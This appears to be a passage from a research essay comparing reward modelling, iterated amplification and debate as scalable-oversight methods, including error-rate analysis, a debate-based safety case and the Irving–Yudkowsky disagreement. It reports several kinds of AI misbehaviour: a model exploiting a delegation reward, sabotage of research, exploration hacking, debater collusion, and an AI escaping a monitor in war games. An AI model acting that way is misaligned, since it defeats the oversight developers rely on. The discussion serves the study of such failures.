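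This method resembles iterated amplification in using a tree of copies, but amplification is meant to produce answers that reflect the judgement of the person coordinating the copies. Gandhi and colleagues instead reward whatever way of splitting the task leads to more successes. A program scores the subtasks in the crafting game, and GPT-5-mini scores them in the other two tests. If the scorer consistently misses some kind of error, there is no person in the tree to catch it.

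| Method | Who splits the task | Who combines the parts | What people judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original amplification | A person | A person | How to split and combine |
| Ought's arguments | An expert | A fixed rule | Single steps |
| Book summaries | A fixed procedure | The model | Summaries at each step |
| Xu and colleagues | The model | The model | Parts the model is unsure about |
| Recursive agents | The model | The model | Nothing during training |

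Xu and colleagues reversed the roles that Christiano and colleagues gave to people and models. In the Xu experiment, the model divided up the task and interpreted the replies, while people worked on the parts. A person dividing up the gardening transcript would probably have remembered to ask about the link.

In one of Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, a model exploited a reward for delegation. When the researchers based the bonus on the number of successful subtasks instead of their average success, the model created large numbers of easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success on the real tasks collapsed after about 40 training steps. Basing the bonus on average success fixed this problem. A person reading the subtasks could also have seen that they were unnecessary, even if nobody had foreseen the exploit when designing the reward.

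Splitting a task can still make an agent's work easier to inspect, even if no person takes part in the work. Wu and colleagues point out that a reader who doubts a statement in a book summary can trace it through the lower-level summaries to the original passage. But this helps only if someone has time to look, and it is less useful for finding what the summaries left out.

### Which tasks split well?

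The tasks that split well in these studies have parts that a worker can complete without knowing the rest of the task, and results that fit into a short message. For example, a worker can write a prime-number test or look up a date without knowing what it will be used for. The parts can depend on each other. Delegation improved accuracy both in the crafting game, where 84% of delegated subtasks ran at the same time as others, and in the web research, where only 2% did because each search depended on the last. It made the model 2.5 times as fast on the hardest crafting tasks but 18 times slower on the research questions.

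A task splits badly when several requirements have to be met together. Many of the science questions that went wrong in Xu and colleagues' study were of this kind, such as identifying a molecule from its spectrum, its symmetry and how chemists could make it. Someone working on one clue can't tell which possible molecules fit the others. On some questions GPT-5-mini was at least 90% confident about every part and still reached the wrong answer, and the step that combined the parts couldn't catch the mistake.

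A task is also hard to split when the importance of a detail in one part depends on another part. Examples include irony in a film review, a clue in a mystery and a suspicious link in a gardening lesson. A worker who sees only the part containing the detail doesn't know it is worth reporting, and whoever combines the reports cannot ask about something nobody mentioned. Developers can give each worker more context, as Wu and colleagues did by including earlier summaries, but the worker then has more to read. In the relay, reading the notes could use up a player's entire turn.

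To detect deception, Xu and colleagues suggest showing people the whole conversation with the suspicious passages highlighted. People would still be judging the real question, much as they do with critiques. But this is practical only for conversations short enough for one person to read in full.

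## How do the three methods treat the same question?

Suppose an engineering firm's long report on an old bridge concludes that trams can run over it. The city council wants to know whether the evidence supports that conclusion. The conclusion rests on two claims, that the steelwork is sound and the foundations are sound. Each of these rests on two smaller claims, and so on for ten levels. At the bottom are 1,024 basic questions, such as whether the thickness given for one steel plate matches the photograph of the gauge. The conclusion holds only if every answer is yes.

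In reward modelling, each person judges the whole report. Developers might give a hundred engineers an hour each to read it, then have them choose between two reviews by a chatbot, one favourable and one critical. If the report contains one false reading and only ten engineers find it, the favourable review wins by 90 to 10, and the best-fitting reward model scores that review 2.2 points higher. By hiring a thousand engineers, developers would only measure the same 90% more precisely.

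In amplification, copies of the model answer all 1,024 basic questions in the tree, and a person combines the answers in pairs, which takes another 1,023 steps. Debate follows a single path through the tree. Alice claims that the report supports its conclusion, Bob says which of her two supporting claims is false, Alice splits that claim, and Bob chooses again. After ten choices, the judge answers one basic question. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) compares this to the difference between breadth-first and depth-first search.

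The two methods also differ in who answers the smaller questions, which Christiano and colleagues consider the largest conceptual difference between them. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each one, so a copy asked about one steel plate gains nothing from a particular verdict on the trams. In debate, the answers come from a debater whose training rewards it for defending a position on the main question. Debate needs Bob to argue against Alice because she does gain from a particular verdict.

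### What an error rate of 1% does

Suppose the bridge report is sound, and whoever answers a basic question gets it wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody checks for them, the chance that all the answers are right is

$$0.99^{1024}\approx 0.00003,$$

or about 0.003%. On average ten answers will be wrong, and one false "no" is enough to reject the report. Amplification would therefore reject practically every report, sound or not.

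Errors compound even though the training loop never builds the whole tree at once, because the model learns each level from the level below, and each right answer depends on two right answers there. Accuracy falls from 99% to 98% after one round, 85% after four, 53% after six and 0.003% after ten.

Debate needs only one ruling, which is right 99% of the time if the judge's errors are random. But the 1% error rate could instead come from ten particular questions that the judge misunderstands and always gets wrong. Bob can then defeat a sound report every time by choosing, at every level, the half that contains one of those ten. A dishonest Alice can also benefit if her report's only flaw concerns a question the judge misunderstands, because Bob will lose even if he leads the debate straight to the flaw.

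Repeating each question corrects random slips. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, collect answers to each step until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and there are $s$ steps, the chance of getting every step right is at least

$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}.$$

The sound bridge report has a 90% chance of being accepted with a lead of two votes and a 99.9% chance with a lead of three. A lead of three takes only about 3,100 answers on average, because the first three votes usually agree. The table gives the chance of acceptance under each method.

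| | Random slips in 1% of answers | Ten questions the judge always gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification, one answer per question | 0.003% | 0% |
| Amplification, lead of three votes | 99.9% | 0% |
| Debate, one ruling | 99% | 0% if Bob finds one of the ten |

Meyerson and colleagues tested the voting rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs. With 20 discs, it takes just over a million moves. They had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, choose each move in a separate call and required the winning move to lead by three votes. They completed the puzzle without an error. The conditions were favourable because every prompt contained the correct strategy, so the model only had to carry it out, and because each move had one right answer that a program could match exactly.

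Even here the errors were not fully independent. The first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced the problem by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, because the model often produced these after its reasoning had gone wrong.

### Arguments with evidence to spare

Some debate protocols make it easier for Bob to find a flaw. When there are only 1,024 basic questions, Alice could write out all her answers for Bob to check, though *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calls this approach infeasible in most cases.

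The protocol proposed in that paper, in which Bob picks sub-claims at random, saves no rulings on the bridge report. When both halves of a claim must be true, he has an even chance of picking the half with the flaw, so over ten levels he finds a single flaw in one of every 1,024 debates on average. Finding it with 95% probability would take about 3,070 debates, three times as many rulings as asking every question once. The judge's errors would also make the flaw hard to detect, because they would lose a sound report 1% of these debates, and a report with one flaw would lose 1.1%.

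Both methods do much better if the argument contains spare evidence. Suppose the engineers support each claim with three smaller claims, any two of which would be enough. Ten levels now lead to 59,049 basic questions. In amplification, two of the three answers must be wrong to spoil the answer above them. With random errors of 1%, this happens with probability

$$3(0.01)^2-2(0.01)^3\approx 0.0003$$

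at the first level, and less than once in a million at the second. Errors now shrink from level to level, whereas before they grew. Systematic errors matter less too. Overturning the conclusion takes at least $2^{10}=1{,}024$ wrong answers, and 1% of the questions is only 590.

Debate benefits in a similar way. If Alice claims that all three supports hold at every level, each debate with random selection has at least about a 1 in 58 chance of exposing a false conclusion, so 172 debates would catch it with 95% probability if the judge made no mistakes. UK AISI's proposal to let Bob overrule the judge on a small share of questions also depends on how much spare evidence the argument has. With a 1% allowance, Bob could overrule ten answers in the original argument, where one would be enough to defeat it. In the argument with three supports he could overrule 590, but that would be too few.

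The engineers' three pieces of evidence for each claim may not be independent, though. If all three are measurements from one badly calibrated gauge, they can all be wrong for the same reason. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate and recursive reward modelling may not work on hard, fuzzy tasks because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

### When people disagree about a basic question

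So far every basic question has had a right answer. The slides *Iterated Amplification and Debate* give an example where this is less clear. They break down the question of how to distribute all public health resources until they reach the claim that saving 20 minutes of someone's life is better than saving 10, all else being equal. Nearly everybody would agree, but this is still a value judgement. Splitting a question into parts leaves its value judgements to whoever answers the parts.

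The bridge report might contain ten such questions, such as whether residents should tolerate a week's closure every winter. Suppose 60% of residents answer yes to each question, and their answers are independent. Then only $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, of residents answer yes to all ten, so a vote on the whole plan would reject the trams by 99.4% to 0.6% even though a majority said yes to every question. Political theorists call this conflict the discursive dilemma.

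The three methods answer the question differently, even if everyone agrees on the facts about the bridge. In reward modelling, people judge the whole plan, so it would favour rejecting the trams. Amplification would approve them if developers took a majority vote on each of the ten basic questions, but would almost certainly reject them if one resident answered all ten. Repeated voting, which worked well against slips, would treat the 40% in the minority as people who had slipped. In a debate, Bob would look for a question on which the judge sides with the minority, and he would find at least one with 99.4% of judges.

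A council could use debate or amplification for the 1,014 factual questions and ask residents about the other ten. Someone would still have to decide which questions belong in which group, and whether residents should vote on the ten separately or on the plan as a whole. Neither debate nor amplification provides a way to make these decisions, so the council would need one of the voting rules that apply to reward modelling.

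The next table compares the methods on the original bridge report. The times are based on the assumptions that an annotator reads for an hour and that each step of amplification takes a person two minutes.

| | Reward modelling | Iterated amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people answer | Which review of the whole report is better? | How should I split this question, and what do the replies add up to? | Who is right about the last point in dispute? |
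| Aggregation rule | A score fitted to everyone's choices | The person's way of combining replies, here "yes only if both are yes" | The ruling on one point decides the whole question |
| What becomes of disagreement | It blends into the score, in which a minority may leave little trace | The model imitates whoever gave the examples, perhaps inconsistently | The judge's own view prevails, so the result depends on who judges |
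| Fatal errors | Mistakes that most annotators share | Any uncorrected error on which the conclusion depends, or a question nobody asks | A mistake towards which a debater can steer, or a flaw Bob can't find |
| Human time | 100 hours for 100 annotators | 68 hours, or far less once a model imitates the person | Perhaps half an hour |
| Main assumption | People can judge the whole answer | People can split the question and combine the replies | Refuting a lie is easier than telling one |

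Debate may need less than half an hour. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge of a tree with ten levels has to read at most 11 bits, which here are Bob's ten choices and the answer to the last question. A human judge would also need some context.

### Using the methods together

The methods can also supply each other with judgements. If the council had 10,000 engineering reports, people might judge debates about 500 of them. Developers could turn each verdict into a choice between a favourable and a critical review, train a reward model on these choices, and use it to grade reviews of the other 9,500. The debates would help people judge the hard cases, and the reward model would save them from judging all 10,000.

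Elasky and colleagues studied debate as a way to produce training labels. They describe a series of methods for labelling an answer. In the first method where the judge assesses someone else's work, the judge sees only the answer. In the next, it also sees the author's defence of the answer, and debate adds a critic. Adding the critic improved the labels for three of their five pairs of models, but the researchers did not train a model on those labels.

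A reward model trained on debate verdicts would have the weaknesses of both methods. If debaters can steer judges towards questions the judges misunderstand, the reward model will learn their mistakes and repeat them on the other 9,500 reports. If the judges split 60 to 40 over a week's closure, fitting the score will settle the disagreement by a voting rule, as it does with ordinary annotators.

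Amplification can help at the judging stage. Before an engineer chooses between two reviews, one copy of the model could check the gauge readings and another the load calculations. This is the idea behind recursive reward modelling. The engineer could use the same help to judge the last point in a debate. In amplification, developers could also train the model that asks the smaller questions so that it looks for contradictions in the answers, which would be much the same job as Bob's.

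### Comparing them on one scale

Most experiments on debate report how often the judge chose the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this is the wrong measure for comparing methods. They imagine a judge who believes whatever the model says. If the model is right 90% of the time, so is the judge, which may be more accurate than a careful debate with a weak judge. But this judge provides no oversight, because they would believe a lie just as readily.

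They propose measuring how much better a model does by telling the truth. For each question, they run the procedure once with a model that argues for the true answer and once with a model that argues for the false one. The agent score difference is

$$\text{ASD}=\log p_{\text{true}}-\log p_{\text{false}},$$

where $p_{\text{true}}$ is the judge's confidence in the true answer after hearing a model argue for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the judge's confidence in the false answer after hearing a model argue for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives 1 in both cases, so the difference is zero. The two numbers come from separate runs and need not add up to one.

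For their results, the researchers replaced the logarithms with a formula that simplifies to $2(p_{\text{true}}-p_{\text{false}})$, which avoids infinite scores by ranging only from −2 to 2. They used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models, some with calculators, as the debaters and consultants.

| Procedure | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge decides alone | 1.24 |
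| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Judge questions one consultant | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Having the judge read one argument, a simplified stand-in for RLHF, gave models no more reason to be truthful than having the judge ignore them and reward whichever answer it already believed. Questioning a consultant was much worse, apparently because the conversation gave the consultant more chances to mislead the judge. Debate did best, but only slightly better than the judge alone. Their scores correspond to an average confidence in the right answer of 84% to 86% after a debate and 81% for the judge alone.

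The measure has weaknesses. The researchers told each model which answer to defend and did not train any of them, so the result shows what a model would gain by lying only if current models are good at pretending to lie. An average can also hide the cases that matter most. If the judge of the bridge report gave truth the full score of 2 on 1,014 questions and −2 on the other ten, the average would be 1.96, nearly perfect, and Bob would still win every debate. For this reason, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that later work look at the worst scores.

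Engels and colleagues (2025), whose study Elasky and colleagues summarise, also used a common scale. They compared four contests between an overseer and a system trying to get past it: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for back doors in code, and war games. For the same gap in playing strength, overseers succeeded most often in debate. They did not test reward modelling or amplification.

Nearly all such tests leave out amplification. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* compared debate, consultancy and judges working alone. Its models had no debate training, although the theoretical guarantee of accurate supervision applies only once training has converged. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* covers amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling, but by argument alone. It assesses whether each would train for the right goal, whether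 the model would adopt that goal, and whether the method could compete on cost and performance.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks. OpenAI's work on summarising books is a partial exception, because it used a realistic task but tested a fixed way of splitting it rather than the full training loop. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* says it is too early to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and process reward models (which grade each step of a model's reasoning) for agents in real use.

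No published experiment seems to have tried all three methods on the same questions with the same people and the same number of human hours. Researchers could take 200 engineering reports, plant one error in half of them, and give each method 100 hours of engineers' time. Some errors should be ones that engineers usually miss, since random errors would make debate look better than it is. A second set of reports could include questions on which residents disagree, to show whose view each method follows. Nobody seems to have compared even two of the methods on such questions.

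## Could any of them supervise systems far more capable than people?

Most experiments on these methods have used tasks with known answers, so researchers could check the results. If a system were far more capable than any expert, nobody could check its answers this way, and developers would have to decide without that check whether to trust their method of supervision.

### A safety case for debate

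A developer in that position could write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a model that is slightly more capable than people and was trained through debate. The model does AI research inside the company that made it, and the main worry is that it will sabotage the research, for instance by faking results. For each question, it works for perhaps twelve hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, then sends back a paper. Developers reset the datacentre before the next question.

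The argument makes four claims:

1. Training has taught both debaters to play close to their best.
2. When both play that well, the model's answers are wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small in use, because developers keep putting the model's work up for debate and retraining it on the verdicts.
4. The model cannot do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The table shows what each claim depends on and what kind of evidence a developer would offer. Much of this evidence does not exist yet.

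| Claim | What has to be true | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good debaters can exist with realistic computing power | A proof | Theory |
| 1 | Further training no longer improves the debaters much | Training records and a look at the outputs | Experiment |
| 1 | Training can find good play in a practical amount of time | Results about much simpler games | Theory, but weak |
| 1 | The main danger is debaters who don't explore | "Mostly a hunch" | Neither |
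| 1 | The debaters have explored well enough to find good arguments | No known method | Neither |
| 2 | Debate gives nearly the same answer as examining every possible argument | A proof | Theory |
| 2 | Examining every argument would lead to the truth | Theoretical arguments | Theory |
| 2 | Human judges, and the model that imitates them, make few systematic errors | Trial debates and tests of the model | Experiment |
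| 2 | Small errors in the parts don't change the conclusion | Left blank | Neither |
| 3 | Retraining keeps up with changes in the model's work | The design of the retraining, with checks that it runs properly | Theory |
| 4 | Sabotage takes many bad actions | Experts' analysis of possible attacks | Neither |
| 4 | The model can't take that many in one run | A calculation from its error rate | Theory |

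The largest gap concerns exploration, because training can reward only the arguments that a debater tries. If Bob could make a decisive objection to Alice's answer but never does, training never reinforces it, and the debates may settle into a pattern that looks like good play. When a model holds back arguments in this way to avoid being changed, researchers call it exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to guarantee that it isn't happening. One possible test is to stop training Alice and keep training Bob. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she was already playing well. But the same model plays both sides, so Bob could hold back during this test too.

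The last claim also needs more than a low average error rate. Suppose sabotage takes ten bad actions, and the model takes 1,000 actions per run and gets an average of one in a thousand wrong. If its errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But if they are not independent, the same error rate could mean nine flawless runs and a tenth with ten bad actions. Resetting the datacentre stops one run from leaving plans for the next, though Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

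They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. It also applies only where a few errors can do little harm, which probably won't be true of the most dangerous systems. They hope developers could use early systems under these conditions to find better methods. The case excludes questions that involve value judgements, so it doesn't address the disagreement problem.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases in general for justifying systems after developers have built them, whereas older safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life. The criticism is only partly fair to the debate sketch, which specifies how developers should train the model and keep retraining it.

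### What happens as the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly supervision fails as the supervised system grows more capable than its supervisor. They had language models of different strengths play debate and three other games. In Mafia, five villagers tried to identify a secret enemy. In another game, an inspector looked for a back door hidden in a program. In the last, a war game narrated by another model, a monitor tried to stop an AI from escaping.

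Each model received separate scores for playing the overseer, $E_G$, and its opponent, $E_H$. The overseer's chance of winning is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model on the scale that chess players use. An overseer whose score is 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues then related a model's score at each game to its general ability $g$, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena:

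$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & \text{if } g\le g_1\\ E_1+\alpha\,(g-g_1) & \text{if } g_1<g<g_2\\ E_2 & \text{if } g\ge g_2.\end{cases}$$

A model with capability below $g_1$ is too weak to play, and capability beyond $g_2$ doesn't raise its score further. Between the two, its score rises linearly with slope $\alpha$. In debate, more capable judges did better on three of four sets of questions, while more capable debaters had little more success at misleading them. In the back-door game, attackers gained more from general ability than inspectors did.

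Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points more capable than the first overseer. Their estimates were 9.4% for the war game, 10.0% for back doors, 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for debate. Debate's higher rate means little, because a judge tossing a coin would be right half the time, whereas a player acting at random would almost never win the other games. The rates fall further as the gap grows, with debate levelling off at about 50%.

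These estimates allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Recursive reward modelling works in a similar way. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage at the game when both sides are equally capable, and each point of general ability adds a point of playing strength. Directly supervising a system 400 points more capable then succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. If the overseer has no initial advantage, splitting the gap lowers the chance of success, from 9% with one step to 6% with two.

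The exact percentages deserve little weight. The researchers told the models to deceive instead of training them to, extended the fitted lines without an upper limit, and assumed the stages were independent. Chatbot Arena ratings reflect which answers people like as well as how capable a model is.

### Good rewards and good motives

Even a judge who never made a mistake would be grading only a model's behaviour. Two models could answer honestly throughout training, one because honesty is its goal and the other because honest answers help it achieve a different goal. They would earn the same rewards, so training would not favour the first. They may behave differently once the second model can achieve its goal without the judge's approval.

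*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. It argues that human extinction is the expected outcome if developers build such AI with anything like current methods.

Buhl and colleagues reply to part of this objection. They argue that if developers keep judging and retraining the model while it is in use, the training keeps rewarding honesty, and developers don't need to know the model's goals. This helps only if the model can't do serious damage, such as escaping or seizing control, before the next round of retraining.

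There is also some evidence that good behaviour in training can produce good behaviour elsewhere. In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate and is now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours about an OpenAI study in which the benefits of training on good behaviour spread to other situations. But bad behaviour spreads too, since models that learned to write insecure code also began to praise dictators.

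Irving trusts this kind of generalisation less than many researchers at the large laboratories do. Around 2022 he worked on a DeepMind model that had learned to answer factual questions without being racist. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Reed suggested that more capable models would not make this mistake. Irving accepted that they may generalise better, but all the evidence comes from models that people can still supervise, and he expects a sharp change once people no longer can.

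### Judges who make the same mistake

Irving and Yudkowsky debated for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. In the version gustaf published in November (*Transcript*, 2026), Yudkowsky begins by saying that aligning superintelligence is probably beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving indicates strong disagreement.

Yudkowsky's main challenge to debate concerned errors that judges share. In *Cat-Belling Problems* (2026), he recalls asking Irving to imagine judges who toss coins. Debate could not work with them, so for debate to work, real judges must have some property that coin-tossers lack. Yudkowsky asked what that property was. He ruled out the answer that judges' errors are unbiased and cancel out, because he thinks this is false of people. By his account, Irving called it a good question and said he might need to answer later.

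The UK AI Security Institute, where Irving used to be chief scientist, suggested a possible answer when it proposed letting Bob overrule the judge on a small share of questions. On that view, debate can work with biased judges if they are wrong rarely enough for a well-supported argument to survive, whereas coin-tossers are wrong half the time. But people may also be wrong too often on the questions to which trained debaters would steer them. Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of their case to secure.

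Yudkowsky argues from history that groups of people are bad at recognising the better argument. His example is a contest in which the foundation Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays disputing its forecasts, which put human-level AI at around 2050 and the risk of catastrophe at 5%. According to Yudkowsky, all the prizes went to essays arguing for later dates and lower risks, although someone had already explained correctly why AI would come sooner. A single contest is weak evidence, and its judges had no debaters to narrow the dispute to points they could check.

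One reader of the essay replied that the objection applies to every plan, because people working on alignment without AI would also disagree, and somebody would have to decide who was right. That is a fair reply to anyone who prefers human research to debate, but it doesn't make the judges any better. Yudkowsky says science copes with disagreement because a decisive experiment eventually convinces most people, but nobody can yet run such an experiment on a superintelligence.

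In the June interview, Irving had agreed that nobody has shown that any current method will work at scale, and he wanted AI development to slow down at once. But he thought researchers could discover many of the obstacles in advance with mathematical models and carefully designed small experiments. The experiments with human debaters had revealed obfuscated arguments in this way, years before any model could produce them at a superhuman level. He also expected AI to speed up the theoretical work, because computers can check proofs.

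In *Cat-Belling Problems*, Yudkowsky compares plans to have AI solve alignment to a perpetual-motion machine whose inventors have built only the half that works. Developers can easily check that their models are becoming more capable, but he knows of no public proposal for checking whether a model's answers about alignment are honest or correct. Irving's proofs partly answer this objection, because a checked proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. People would still have to judge whether those assumptions describe a real superintelligence.

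### Shared and separate weaknesses

Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, according to Patel's summary of a November interview (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He thought better graders and fixes for reward hacking should help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AI systems will find the solution. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow down.

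Combining approaches could give good odds of success even if each would probably fail alone. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working, their failures were independent and one success was enough, the overall chance of success would be 78%. But reward modelling, amplification and debate are unlikely to fail independently, because several objections apply to all of them.

The objection about motives applies to all three methods. Amplification in its original form trains a model to copy answers instead of earning a reward, but a model can copy every answer correctly and still have a different goal. Errors that people share also affect all three methods, as they did with the bridge report.

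Irving told Reed that obfuscated arguments are a problem for amplification and constitutional AI as well as debate, and that the field has no good solution. Reward modelling is at least as vulnerable to them, since annotators usually get no help in looking for errors.

Other objections apply mainly to one method. Only ordinary reward modelling relies on people judging a whole answer unaided, so it should fail first as answers become harder to assess. Amplification is the only method that needs people to split every hard question into parts they can handle, and in 2018 Yudkowsky doubted that they could.

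Debate depends on the two AI debaters remaining opponents. Yudkowsky worries that AI systems might cooperate and sacrifice themselves for one another, and Engels and colleagues did not include collusion in their tests. The zero-sum rules discourage collusion only if a debater wants the reward more than whatever the two could gain by cooperating, and because the debaters are copies of one model, they may well want the same things.
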